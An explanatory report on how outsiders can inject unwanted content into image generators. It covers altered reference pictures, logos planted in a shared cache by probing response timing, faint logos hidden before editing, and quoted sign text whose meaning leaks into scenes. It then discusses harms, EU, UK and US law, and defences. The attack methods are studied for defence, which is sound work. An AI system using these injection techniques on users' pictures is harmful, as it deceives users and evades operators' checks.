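An outsider can sometimes change a picture without adding words to the prompt or getting someone to load an embedding file. Many image services accept reference pictures, edit existing images and draw exact words on signs and posters, and some reuse work from earlier requests to save computing. Researchers have used each of these features to put something the user did not ask for into a picture.

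### Reference pictures that become vectors

An image prompt adapter lets a user supply a picture, such as a watercolour to set the style, along with a text prompt like "a photo of a cat". *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used one built for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A CLIP image encoder summarises the picture in one vector. A small network then turns this vector into four, each the same length as a text vector.

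The simplest way to use the four vectors would be as appended embeddings, added to the end of the conditioning sequence. Some earlier adapters did this, but Ye and colleagues found that the results followed the reference picture only loosely. In their tests, the average CLIP similarity between the result and the reference was 0.65 and 0.74 for two adapters of this kind, compared with 0.83 for IP-Adapter. They think the generator loses details of the picture because it learned its key and value matrices from text.

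This is consistent with the success of the added vectors in the SAGE experiment, because SAGE tunes a vector to one generator and one aim, while an adapter has to convert any picture a user uploads.

IP-Adapter gives the picture a cross-attention calculation of its own and adds the result to that of the text:

output = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ × Attention(Q, K′, V′)

K and V come from the text vectors, as before, while K′ and V′ come from the four picture vectors through newly trained matrices. Both calculations use the same queries, Q. The factor λ sets the picture's strength, and the picture has no effect when λ is zero.

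Each calculation has its own softmax, so the picture vectors don't take attention weight from the text. At λ = 1, the four picture vectors have as much total weight as all 77 text vectors. A reference picture gets this weight automatically, whereas an appended embedding has to take its weight from the user's words.

The adapter adds about 22 million parameters and leaves the generator unchanged, so it works with many community versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training. Any service that offers such an adapter lets users bring in vectors from outside, even if its interface accepts only words and pictures. Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) found in *Mind the Trojan Horse* that altered reference pictures can make ordinary users' requests produce unwanted output.

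#### Encoders trained to resist altered inputs

Blocking the unwanted output is only a partial remedy, because a user who made an innocent request still gets no picture. Chen, Dong and Xie tested existing defences and found that some failed to stop the attack, others reduced output quality too much, and none restored the picture the user wanted.

They then replaced the adapter's CLIP image encoder with one that had undergone adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs so that it responds to them much as it would to the originals. They report that this was effective against the attack they studied. It probably makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker who knew about the new encoder could look for alterations that work on it. Lowering λ would also reduce the influence of an altered picture, but it would do the same to every legitimate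 reference picture.

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained CLIP's text encoder, which they say earlier work had neglected. Image generators using the new encoder produced better pictures from tampered text. This encoder might help against the added words that Yang and colleagues found, but not against a vector appended after encoding.

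### Logos planted in a shared cache

Generating an image takes dozens of steps. Because many users ask for similar images, approximate caching saves time by starting a new image from a half-finished one that the service made for someone else.

NIRVANA, a system from Adobe, stores the unfinished picture at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the generation steps. It compares each new prompt with the stored prompts using CLIP similarity. If the best match scores above about 0.65, NIRVANA starts from one of that match's unfinished pictures and completes the remaining steps with the new prompt. It skips more steps when the match is closer. If no stored prompt scores high enough, it makes the picture from scratch and stores the unfinished stages for later users.

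A similarity threshold of 0.65 between two texts is not very strict, since similarly worded prompts can have similar CLIP vectors even when their subjects differ. A user can therefore start from a picture of a rather different subject.

The contents of a cached picture are hard to undo, because the early generation steps determine most of a picture and a cached one can replace up to half of all the steps. The new prompt may change little more than the details.

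#### The experiment

In *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Sun, Jie and Liu (2025) built their own copy of NIRVANA on rented hardware and ran it with FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Their attacker is an ordinary customer who can only send prompts and look at the results.

The attacker first has to work out which prompts the cache contains. A picture that starts from the cache arrives sooner, by about 0.9 seconds on FLUX even if the system skips only a tenth of the steps. Pictures that start from the same stored stage also have similar layouts. Sun and colleagues used these two clues to reconstruct approximate versions of other people's prompts. Recovering one took a median of 4,385 test prompts, though fewer for each when a single run recovered several.

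They then rewrote the recovered prompts to mention a logo, staying as close as possible to the original, and submitted them. Once the service had stored the results, anyone who sent a similar prompt could start from a picture that already contained the logo.

The main test used six logos with 50 prompts each. The researchers replayed a million real prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection, and also ran the test on Lexica, a smaller one. An image-recognition model checked the results for logos.

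| Model and prompt collection | Requests that reused a planted picture | Of these, results with a visible logo |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX, DiffusionDB | 3,646 | 2,104 (58%) |
| FLUX, Lexica | 1,226 | 863 (70%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DiffusionDB | 4,931 | 1,360 (28%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3, Lexica | 838 | 180 (21%) |

Stable Diffusion 3 did worse partly because it is poor at drawing logos. Sun and colleagues used the medium-sized version, which often leaves out a logo even when the prompt asks for one.

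The percentages look high because they include only requests that reused a planted picture. On FLUX, logos appeared in 2,104 results from a million prompts, or about one in 475. The share would be lower if Sun and colleagues replayed the million prompts separately for each logo, which is unclear from their description. A user of such a service would rarely see a planted logo, but the attacker would get logos into about 2,000 pictures with 300 prompts, plus the many needed to explore the cache.

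The careful rewriting helped only moderately. When Sun and colleagues instead inserted the logo's description at a random place in the recovered prompts, they got 1,580 logos on FLUX with DiffusionDB, three-quarters as many as with careful rewriting.

#### How long planted pictures last

Sun and colleagues report that planted entries stayed in the cache for about 44 hours, but that figure comes from a different experiment, in which two people used rare words to leave each other messages in the cache. The researchers replayed 14 million prompts in their original order and measured how long the messages lasted. The figure is for a 100-gigabyte cache, and smaller caches dropped the messages sooner.

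Logos could well last longer in the cache than the messages, because NIRVANA tends to discard entries that are seldom reused. Ordinary users hardly ever reused the messages, but they reused each planted logo picture about 12 times on average in the main FLUX test. Sun and colleagues did not directly measure how long the logos lasted.

A smaller cache discards the original entries sooner, so more users match the planted versions. Two simpler rules for discarding entries also led to more of these matches than NIRVANA's own rule.

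#### Three untested countermeasures

Sun and colleagues suggest three remedies, but they tested none of them:

- The service could choose at random among several similar entries instead of always taking the closest one. Fewer users would then start from a planted picture, but some still would, and a poorer match might lower the quality of everyone's results.
- A filter could look for logos in stored prompts and finished pictures. It would miss a planted object that isn't a logo, such as a bicycle in a garden scene.
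- The operator could slow down or block customers who send floods of prompts. This looks promising because exploring the cache takes thousands of requests, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

Giving each customer a separate cache would stop one customer from affecting another. It would also remove most of the savings, which depend on strangers asking for similar pictures.

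No real users saw the logos, and Sun and colleagues informed NIRVANA's developers. The attack works only on services that share unfinished pictures between customers, and customers usually cannot tell whether a service does this. The attack is a clear case of injection, because the logo serves an outsider's aim and the user has only sent a prompt.

### Faint logos in pictures sent for editing

People often generate an image with one model and edit it with another, for instance to add a car to a street scene. Editing models such as Gemini and GPT Image take the original image and a written instruction as input. They may process and redraw the whole image even for a small change, so details too faint for a person to see can affect the result.

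In May 2026, Sun, Hon and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the cache attack, tested this with logos in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*. They drew each logo into a picture by changing the red, green and blue values of its pixels by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. According to a standard measure of the smallest difference people can see, changes of 1 or 2 were invisible for all six logos, and changes of 4 or more were always visible. The study involved no human viewers, so it doesn't show whether someone who looked closely at a good screen would notice anything.

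#### The effect of the background and the request

In a first experiment, Sun and colleagues used 100 pictures with plain backgrounds, each containing a faint Mercedes-Benz logo. The logo appeared in 45% of the results when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to add a car, but in 4% when they asked for a bag. The model evidently used the hidden shape mainly when it suited the requested object.

Plain backgrounds mattered just as much. The editing model rarely drew the logo when the picture was full of colours and textures, because many details were stronger than the faint shape. Larger logos also worked better than smaller ones.

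#### An image service and an altered model

Sun and colleagues then tested two ways of hiding a logo in someone's picture. In the first, the attacker runs a cheap or free image service that adds words to each prompt to get a plain background, then hides the logo in the finished picture. In the second, the attacker distributes an altered version of FLUX.1 that users run on their own computers.

Altering the model was harder because image generators normally learn to ignore such faint patterns. Sun and colleagues first trained it to make pictures with small subjects and large, plain backgrounds. They then trained it to draw the logo clearly, and gradually made the logo fainter. Each logo required its own altered model.

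For each of six logos, the researchers chose 100 pairs of prompts from a public collection. Each pair had one prompt to make a picture and one to edit it. Four of the logos belonged to well-known companies, and two were invented designs, a flower and Mount Fuji. The researchers used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether the logo appeared after editing.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT Image 1.5 | Average |
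|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's service: logo appeared after editing | 52.3% | 36.5% | 44.4% |
| Attacker's model: logo appeared after editing | 44.2% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Attacker's model: logo appeared and had been invisible before | 31.2% | 33.2% | 32.2% |

Without any hidden logo, the same logos appeared in only 2.7% of edited pictures on average, so the hidden shape clearly made the difference.

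Sun and colleagues report attack success rates of 44.4% for the service and 32.2% for the altered model, but the second figure excludes cases in which the logo was already visible before editing. With those cases included, it rises to 43.7%, almost equal to the rate for the service.

The rates for the altered model also count only pictures in which it had hidden a logo. It sometimes failed to hide one, most often the Chanel logo, so the chance for any one picture is lower than the rate in the table.

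All these figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues chose edits closely related to each logo, such as adding a car for Mercedes-Benz. If an attacker hid one logo in every picture, most users' requests would have nothing to do with it, and the rate would probably be nearer to the 4% for bags.

#### Repainting the background

The remedy removes any faint shapes before the picture goes to the editing model. One program finds the plain background areas and another repaints them, so no one needs to know which logo to look for. Sun and colleagues report that this worked in 87.4% of cases against the attacker's service and 92.3% against the altered model.

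They counted every picture without a logo as a success, including those that would have had no logo even without repainting. In the tests of the service, that was more than half of the pictures. Comparing how often the logo appeared is more useful. Without repainting, it appeared in 52.3% of the pictures that Gemini edited. If the test of repainting also used Gemini, which was the default, repainting reduced this to 12.6%, a cut of about three-quarters. The attack probably didn't cause all of the remaining logos, because editing models sometimes draw well-known logos unprompted.

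Repainting had little effect on how well pictures matched their prompts, as measured by CLIP. But CLIP is a poor measure of changes to the background, and someone who had chosen a particular wall or sky would get a slightly different one. Running the 12-billion-parameter repainting model before every edit also adds computation. Users could apply the method themselves, since it needs no access to the workings of either model.

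### Words intended only for a sign

Newer image models can draw legible text. A user might ask for a bus station with a sign and put the words for the sign in quotation marks. The model should copy those words and ignore their meaning. But the text encoder turns the whole prompt into vectors, including the quoted words, and the meaning of those words can affect the rest of the scene. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the sign mentions a brown leather suitcase by a door, and a suitcase appears in the station.

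#### How Li and colleagues measured the leak

For their October 2026 study, Li and colleagues wrote 60 harmless goals. Half concerned part of the picture, such as adding a dog or exactly three umbrellas. The others concerned the whole picture, such as giving it a watercolour style or a view from above. They worded each goal in three ways and placed each version in the quoted text of two prompts, one describing a scene that suited the goal and the other a less suitable scene. This gave six pictures per goal, or 360 per model.

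A vision-language model judged the finished pictures. Reading the sign could have misled it, so a program first located the written words and blurred or covered them. The model then answered two questions about whether the goal was present in the rest of the picture, each with a score from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted a leak if the average was above 0.5.

Two of the researchers also labelled 1,440 of the pictures by hand. By their labels, about 97% of the leaks the judge flagged were real, but it missed about 18% of the leaks they found. The automatic figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Li and colleagues also tested the same prompts with unrelated words on the sign. The average scores for the goals then stayed below 0.5, so the scenes alone did not explain the results.

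| Model | Average leak score | Goals that leaked in at least one of six pictures | Share of requested words drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.727 | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 0.669 | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| FLUX.2 dev | 0.644 | 95.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.535 | 91.7% | 57.3% |
| LongCat | 0.382 | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.379 | 78.3% | 73.7% |

The third column shows how often someone who can try several wordings would succeed at least once, so its average of 88.9% is not the share of pictures that leaked. A goal that leaked in only one picture in three would still leak at least once in six tries about 91% of the time, if each picture were independent. The average scores are a better guide to a single picture, and they vary considerably between models.

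Objects, colours and lighting leaked easily. Goals that involved counting leaked less reliably, in 78% of cases on average. The leak was also stronger when the scene suited the quoted words. For example, a sign that mentions a dog is more likely to make a dog appear in the image if the scene is a park than if it is an office.

#### Accurate lettering does not prevent the leak

A sign's meaning can leak into the rest of the scene even when the model draws the words correctly. Among pictures with a strong leak, the two commercial models, GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano-Banana-2, drew the key word correctly in 92%, while the four open models did so in only 24%.

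Li and colleagues looked for the cause of the leak in FLUX.2 dev. During generation, objects from the quoted text appeared in the scene before the letters were legible. The leak was strongest at about step 20, while the lettering continued to improve until about step 30. This fits the earlier finding that generators form a picture's objects before its details. In pictures with a leaked dog, the attention between text and image linked the quoted words to both the dog and the sign.

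#### Masking and rewriting

Li and colleagues used this difference in timing to reduce the leak. They identified the numbers in the text vectors that contributed most to it, masked them for the first 20 steps, and then restored them so that the model could draw the letters. On 120 requests from a separate test of unwanted content, masking reduced the share with a leak from 97.5% to 65.0%.

Masking also made the lettering slightly worse. On ordinary prompts, the share of words drawn correctly fell from 98.5% to 95.0% with one piece of text and from 93.7% to 86.7% with several. Li and colleagues call the method preliminary. It requires white-box access, and two-thirds of the requests still leaked when it was used.

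Operators without that access could use a language model to rewrite prompts, but this can make the problem worse. With ordinary instructions, one such model repeated words from the quoted text elsewhere in the prompt in 77.5% of cases, which turned part of the sign's text into a direct request. Telling the model to ignore the meaning of the quoted text lowered this to 47.5%, but 72.5% of the pictures still contained unwanted content, compared with 74.2% without rewriting. With a stronger language model, the figure was 52.5%, although its instructions did not mention the problem.

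Li and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and had received no substantive reply by mid-September.

#### When the words come from someone else

In these experiments, the person who wrote the sign's text also wrote the rest of the prompt, so nobody interfered with someone else's request. Interference could occur if an application inserted other people's text into a prompt. For example, a shop's software might make product pictures by placing a customer's slogan in a fixed prompt. A slogan about a dog on a beach could then add a dog to a picture that should show only a mug.

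This would fit Willison's definition of prompt injection, with the slogan as the untrusted text. Li and colleagues did not test such an application, but nothing in their results suggests that the leak depends on who wrote the words.

### Access, visibility and reliability

The four routes make different demands on an outsider:

| Route | What the outsider needs | What the user could notice beforehand | How often it worked |
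|---|---|---|---|
| Altered reference picture | A user who uploads the picture to a service with an adapter | Very little | It worked in tests, but the rates are not comparable |
| Shared cache | An ordinary account and thousands of prompts | Nothing | A logo in 21% to 70% of pictures that reused a planted entry, but in at most 0.2% of all pictures in the main test |
| Faint logo before editing | An image service or model that other people use | Very little, according to a formula for human vision | 44.4% for the service, with edits chosen to suit the logo |
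| Text for a sign | An application that draws other people's words | The words, if the application displays them | 72% to 98% of goals, in at least one of six pictures |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked, because each study counted successes among a different set of pictures. They also measure a weaker effect than an override like Liu and colleagues' added vector, which made the cat the user asked for disappear. The cache and editing studies counted pictures that gained a logo, and Li and colleagues counted pictures that gained whatever the sign described, so the cat could still be there in every case.

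Hiding the input better can make it less reliable. Sun and colleagues found that faint logos hidden in an image appeared more often after editing when the hidden shape was strong enough to see. The quoted words on a sign, which are in plain view, strongly affected even the newest models. The cache is an exception, because a planted picture stays out of sight however clearly it shows the logo. However, this attack is limited because most users never send a prompt that matches the picture.

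An outsider also has limited control over who is affected. A planted picture reaches whoever sends a similar prompt, and a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo has little effect until someone asks for a car. Supplying the text for a sign gives the outsider the most control because the words go straight into a particular picture, but this works only if an application accepts the outsider's text.

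## Who could misuse it, and how much it adds to existing dangers

An outsider who can replace a stranger's picture is a danger only if the new picture harms someone. The technique adds to existing dangers only if the outsider had no easier way to cause the same harm. The full argument for treating appended embeddings as a safety problem therefore needs five premises:

1. An added vector can make the generator ignore the prompt.
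2. An outsider can get such a vector into a system that someone else uses.
3. The resulting picture harms someone.
4. The attacker gains something that cheaper methods do not offer.
5. Existing safeguards miss it.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the override, but only on older models. Outsiders can supply an embedding in a few ways, mainly through downloaded files and custom services. A text filter misses the embedding, but a check on the finished picture may catch some results. The harm and the attacker's advantage need a closer look, because a picture can be harmful even if the embedding did little to help the attacker produce it.

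### Four kinds of victim

There is no documented case of an appended embedding harming a real person. Researchers have produced some of the harmful pictures in the laboratory, while other harms are hypothetical. The last column of this table gives the closest real incident that happened by other means.

| Who is harmed | Evidence that an embedding could do it | Closest documented problem |
|---|---|---|
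| A user who sees a disturbing or illegal picture | Laboratory for disturbing pictures, only conceivable for illegal ones | Ordinary models sexualise some people without an attacker |
| An audience that sees hidden advertising or slanted pictures | Laboratory for pictures of chosen public figures, only conceivable for advertising | Operators have changed users' pictures without telling them |
| An operator blamed for pictures it did not choose | Only conceivable | Public anger at Google and X over their image generators |
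| A person depicted without consent | Laboratory, for public figures | Tens of thousands of shared add-ons that depict real people |

#### The user

Liu and colleagues found some vectors that produced pictures of weapons, drug use, nudity or blood. They warn in their ethics statement that this can happen even when the prompt is "A photo of a cat". They show sample pictures but give no success rate for these targets. A vector like this could upset someone, such as a child using a drawing app. No one has tested whether one could produce illegal pictures, and researchers have good legal reasons not to try.

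On a service with an output checker, a user who asks for something harmless, such as a cat, might get a refusal instead of the picture, and perhaps a warning on their account. If the service suspends accounts automatically after several warnings, an attacker could get people banned without showing them anything. Nobody has reported this happening.

An ordinary fault in the model can produce an unwanted picture from an innocent prompt, so the picture alone is not evidence of an attack. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites earlier research in which image models sexualised women more often than men.

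#### The audience

The vectors that Liu and colleagues found are poorly suited to advertising because they remove everything the user asked for from the picture. Someone who asks for a cat and gets a can of lemonade will discard the picture and try again. Hidden advertising works better if the can appears beside the cat, as with the logos that researchers planted in caches and in pictures sent for editing.

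Producing slanted pictures is a more plausible use. *FameBias* (2024) describes a method that changes a prompt's embeddings so that the picture features a chosen public figure. Unlike earlier attacks of this kind, it does not require retraining the model. If the same politician keeps appearing when a prompt asks for "a politician giving a speech", the user may not notice the manipulation, because the picture fits the request. The method alters the prompt's vectors in general, so it is not direct evidence of what a single appended vector can do.

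One slanted picture would do little harm, but thousands of them in news illustrations or teaching materials could do a good deal. To produce that many, an attacker would need to control something many people use, such as a popular app or an add-on that they include in every prompt.

#### The operator

People generally blame the company whose name is on the product. Google had to pause part of Gemini's image generation in 2024 because of a fault in its own tuning. According to UA.News, in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, X faced international outrage after its chatbot Grok briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people. One fake picture showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini.

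Although neither case involved an embedding planted by an outsider, both suggest that an operator would struggle to convince the public that someone else had caused its bad pictures, especially if it kept no record of the vectors. But an attacker who only wants to embarrass an operator doesn't need to reach other users. They can try prompts on their own account until the service makes a mistake, then publish the result.

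#### The person depicted

The harm to someone who appears in a fake picture depends mostly on what it shows and how many people see it, and is much the same whether or not the user wanted the picture. An injected picture may well do less damage than a deliberate one, because a user who didn't want it has no reason to share it. The exception is software that publishes pictures automatically, for instance in product listings, where the public may be the first to see them.

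*FameBias* provides laboratory evidence that altered embeddings can make real people appear in generated images. Outside the laboratory, people who want such images mostly use other tools, and the scale of that use raises a serious objection to the whole argument.

### Why an embedding may add little

An attacker generally needs white-box access to an image model to find a vector. Anyone with that access can already run the model on their own computer, where no operator checks the prompt or the result, and type a prompt for any picture it can produce. If the model can't draw a particular person, they can download an add-on that lets it do so.

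Hawkins and colleagues counted such add-ons by collecting the records of every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". Models with this tag almost always produced realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Creators had tagged 80% as LoRA files. According to guides, making one took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes.

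They also labelled 15,349 of the more widely used versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, based on each version's name and description. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the versions of Flux, which had been available for only a few months. Of the people depicted, 96% were women.

These figures do not measure how many abusive pictures people made. Someone may use a downloaded file to make thousands of pictures or none, and an add-on for an actor can also make an innocent portrait. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and very few had more explicit tags, but creators had reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people. The count also leaves out privately shared files. Civitai banned models of real people altogether in May 2025, so its public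 collection has since changed, and no comparable count for 2026 seems to exist.

Someone who wants an abusive picture evidently has little use for a hidden embedding, and may not need their own model either. UA.News, citing the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reports that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still reachable in the EU on the day its ban on such tools took effect.

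Attackers with other aims also have simpler and more reliable methods than finding a vector and getting it into someone else's prompt. Someone who wants to shock a particular person can send them a picture. Someone who wants to spread a false picture of a politician can make it and post it from a fake account, with full control over its content and timing. An attacker who runs an image app can rewrite the user's prompt in ordinary words. An attacker who can persuade people to load an unsafe file may be able to run code on their computers, which is far more useful than changing their pictures.

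### People who wanted something else

The people who made those 14.9 million downloads chose the files they loaded. The figure measures how easily willing users can get deepfakes, not the risk to someone who asks for a picture of a cat. Abusers can already make abusive pictures with existing add-ons, so embeddings don't give them new ones, but an injection can show those pictures to people who didn't ask for them.

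An injection also hides who is responsible. Someone who receives a picture by message can block or report the sender, but an injected picture appears in a program the user trusts, in response to the user's own words. The account history shows that the user requested a picture and that the operator's model made it, while the person who planted the vector may not be recorded anywhere. That could protect an attacker who wants to harass someone or discredit a service.

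This reply is right about hidden overrides in general but less convincing about embeddings, because a tampered text encoder or a malicious LoRA file can also change an unsuspecting user's pictures.

An embedding has three advantages over these alternatives. It can be a very small file. It leaves the written prompt and the model's weights unchanged, so someone who checks only those can miss it. And if it is universal, the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask for. These advantages matter when an attacker can insert a vector into someone's prompt but could not change the words or the model without being noticed.

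Such situations probably exist, for example when a company checks the prompts sent to a supplier's remote text encoder but not the vectors it returns. But they are uncommon, and the attacker still has to find a vector that works on that company's generator. The fourth premise therefore fails for people who want abusive pictures for themselves, and holds only in these narrow circumstances for people who want to impose pictures on others.

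### No known use against real users

There appears to be no public report of anyone using an appended embedding to override a real user's picture. Wu and colleagues' censored embeddings came closest in form, because they used the kind of file people download, but they were only tested in experiments.

The absence of reports is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried this attack, because a small one could easily go unnoticed. Image generators often misread prompts, so a user who gets a car instead of a cat will usually blame the model and try again. Few people would think to test the embedding file. An operator that stores written prompts but not vectors would find nothing unusual in its records.

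A large attack would be harder to miss than a small one. If a popular embedding file inserted the same object into thousands of people's pictures, some of them would compare results and find that the problem stopped when they removed the file. People have shared these files since 2022, and no such case has become widely known. Widespread use of this attack is unlikely, both for these reasons and because attackers have easier methods.

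### Responsibility when the user's words were innocent

Suppose a user asks for a cat and the system produces a sexual picture of a real person. The user, the operator and the attacker who planted the vector all contributed to this result, but only the attacker intended it, so the law generally treats them differently.

#### The European Union's ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It applies different tests to providers, who put a system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use one for more than personal purposes.

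A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material deliberately. Under the regulation's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, the ban on use does not cover accidental generation. A designer who asked for a cat and got an intimate picture would therefore not have broken it. Someone who makes pictures purely for private purposes is exempt from the AI Act's duties for deployers, but national criminal law still applies to them.

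A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for this material. A provider without that intent can also break the ban if both the system's design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

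How this applies to an injected embedding is unsettled. The output might well be reproducible, since a vector that works once tends to work again. It is arguably foreseeable too, because Liu and colleagues published their warning in 2023. Much may depend on whether inserting a vector counts as a significant technical modification. If a service accepts only words, an attacker has to alter or break into part of it, which favours the operator. If a service invites customers to upload embeddings or send vectors, using that feature modifies nothing, so the operator has more reason to check what they submit.

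Providers also need safeguards beyond their terms of use. The law firm William Fry, in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), notes that usage restrictions are only one of several measures in the regulation, and thinks a provider would struggle to show that contractual terms alone are adequate. A service that only forbids malicious files in its terms would be in a weak position. So would one that ignored a user's report of an unexplained picture, because under the regulation providers should respond when someone gets around their safeguards.

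The ban applies less clearly to the attacker. It covers AI systems, and a file of 768 numbers is hardly a system by itself. The attacker may not count as a deployer either, if someone else runs the generator. The regulation leaves criminal law in place, and a prosecutor would probably find that easier to use. The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) that the European Commission had published draft guidelines on the bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The final version may settle some of these questions.

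Providers have a strong incentive to take the ban seriously because fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Enforcement is less certain. According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the authorities responsible for the AI Act when the ban took effect, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

#### The United Kingdom and the United States

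In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate picture of an adult without their consent and without a reasonable belief that they consent. The offence has been in force since February 2026. If a user asks for a cat and a planted vector produces such a picture instead, only the person who planted the vector intended it. A court would still have to decide whether that person "creates" a picture generated by someone else's request.

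English courts have held that "making" an indecent image of a child requires a deliberate act by someone who knows what the image is, or is likely to be. That protects a user when the image appears unexpectedly, but not if they then decide to keep it.

In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes, subject to further conditions. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. A user who receives an injected picture and deletes it has not published it. Federal law on child abuse images also requires knowledge, and gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed or reported them.

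An innocent prompt therefore counts strongly in the user's favour in all three legal systems. The user's actions after seeing the picture matter more, because keeping or sharing it is their own choice and not an effect of the injected vector.

#### Pictures that are not intimate or abusive

The EU ban does not cover an injected advertisement, a slanted picture of a politician or a bloody scene. Under the regulation, people can still use national laws that protect their image, privacy and dignity, which could help a public figure pictured without consent. Users and audiences would have to rely on general rules about advertising, consumer protection and contracts.

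Adding a vector to someone else's image service without permission may be illegal whatever the images show. The UK's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both prohibit certain kinds of unauthorised interference with computers, and either could apply even if the vector only replaced cats with cars. The law is less clear if the user willingly downloaded a file containing the vector, because the user authorised its installation but not its hidden effect. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

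The EU also requires AI-generated pictures to carry a machine-readable mark. Viewers can use the mark to identify a picture as AI-generated, but not to check whether the person who requested it got what they asked for.

#### Proving what happened

A legal protection for accidents is of limited use to someone who cannot prove that the picture was an accident. On a hosted service, the operator's records would include the innocent prompt and perhaps the add-on the user had loaded. On a home computer, the main evidence would be the embedding file, which a frightened user might delete along with the picture.

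Someone who made an abusive picture on purpose could also blame a hidden embedding, and the claim would be hard to disprove if nobody had kept the vectors. The written prompt would often settle the matter, since a detailed request for the picture is unlikely to be accidental. A vague prompt used with a downloaded file would be much harder to judge.

*Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models* describes a watermark that a sharing platform builds into an embedding and that a decoder can read in pictures made with it. The method is meant to catch people who misuse an embedding, but in an injection the user is the victim. If the platform gave each downloader a different mark, the mark would lead investigators to that victim. To find the person who planted the vector, they would also need a record of who uploaded the file.

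## Filtering inputs, monitoring embeddings and checking images

An operator that keeps no record of the vectors in a request will struggle to explain an unwanted picture afterwards, so it has good reason to stop one in advance. Suppose a user types "a photo of a cat" and an outsider has added a vector that makes the generator draw a car. The operator could check the request at several points, but the vector does not reach all of them:

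| Defence | What it examines | Does the added vector reach it? | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | The written prompt | No | Written prompts |
| Interface and file controls | Data and files before use | Yes, if it arrives that way | Tampered LoRA files, for one scanner |
| Monitor of the end-of-text vector | One vector from the encoder | Only if it enters before the encoder | Written prompts |
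| Monitor of the conditioning sequence | Every vector the generator receives | Yes | Written prompts |
| Monitoring or steering inside the generator | Numbers the generator computes | Its effects do | Written prompts and backdoored models |
| Output checker | The finished picture | Its effects do, but a car is allowed | Written prompts |
| Comparison of picture and prompt | The picture and the user's words | Its effects do, and a car is not a cat | No published rates for this purpose |

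The third column is based on how the parts of a system connect. No one appears to have tested any of these defences on an appended embedding, so the success rates below may not apply to that attack.

### Text filters

*Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters treat different dialects, tests three text filters that judge prompts in different ways. NSFW-T is a small language model that classifies a prompt as toxic or not. LatentGuard turns the prompt into a vector and measures its similarity to the vectors of known harmful concepts. OpenAI's Moderation API scores each kind of harmful content separately.

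LatentGuard works with vectors, but if it computes them from the written prompt, it would still miss the appended embeddings. All three filters also check only for harmful content, so they would allow a request for a car even if the outsider had typed "car" in the prompt.

A text filter could be more effective against the nonsense words that Yang and colleagues used to replace objects, because those words appear in the prompt. It would have to detect improbable wording instead of harmful meaning.

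### Controls on interfaces and files

The simplest control is to refuse embeddings as input. Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* lists text and images as the model's only inputs. The page for a newer model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*, also lists video, and gives limits of 14 images per prompt and 7 megabytes per directly uploaded file. Neither page describes a way for customers to send embeddings.

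An operator that refuses vectors from customers should also encode all text on its own servers, because a remote encoder could return the wrong vectors.

Services with good reasons to accept vectors can at least check their format. An embedding file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 should contain one or a few rows of 768 ordinary numbers. The server can reject anything with the wrong row length, too many rows, infinite values or a sparse layout. This check would stop the malformed tensors that could crash vLLM, but not a well-formed vector for a car.

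Operators can also limit users to files that someone has reviewed and signed. A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless, so the protection depends on the review. A reviewer could request common objects with the file's placeholder in the ordinary prompt and in the negative prompt, and count how often the objects disappear.

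Checking sample images made with an embedding would quickly expose a vector that always draws a car, but would probably miss one like the Eiffel Tower embedding that produces a teapot only when the prompt mentions a fire. Testing every entry in the 49,408-token vocabulary with one picture each would take about 19 hours at 1.4 seconds per picture, and would still miss any trigger that needs two words together.

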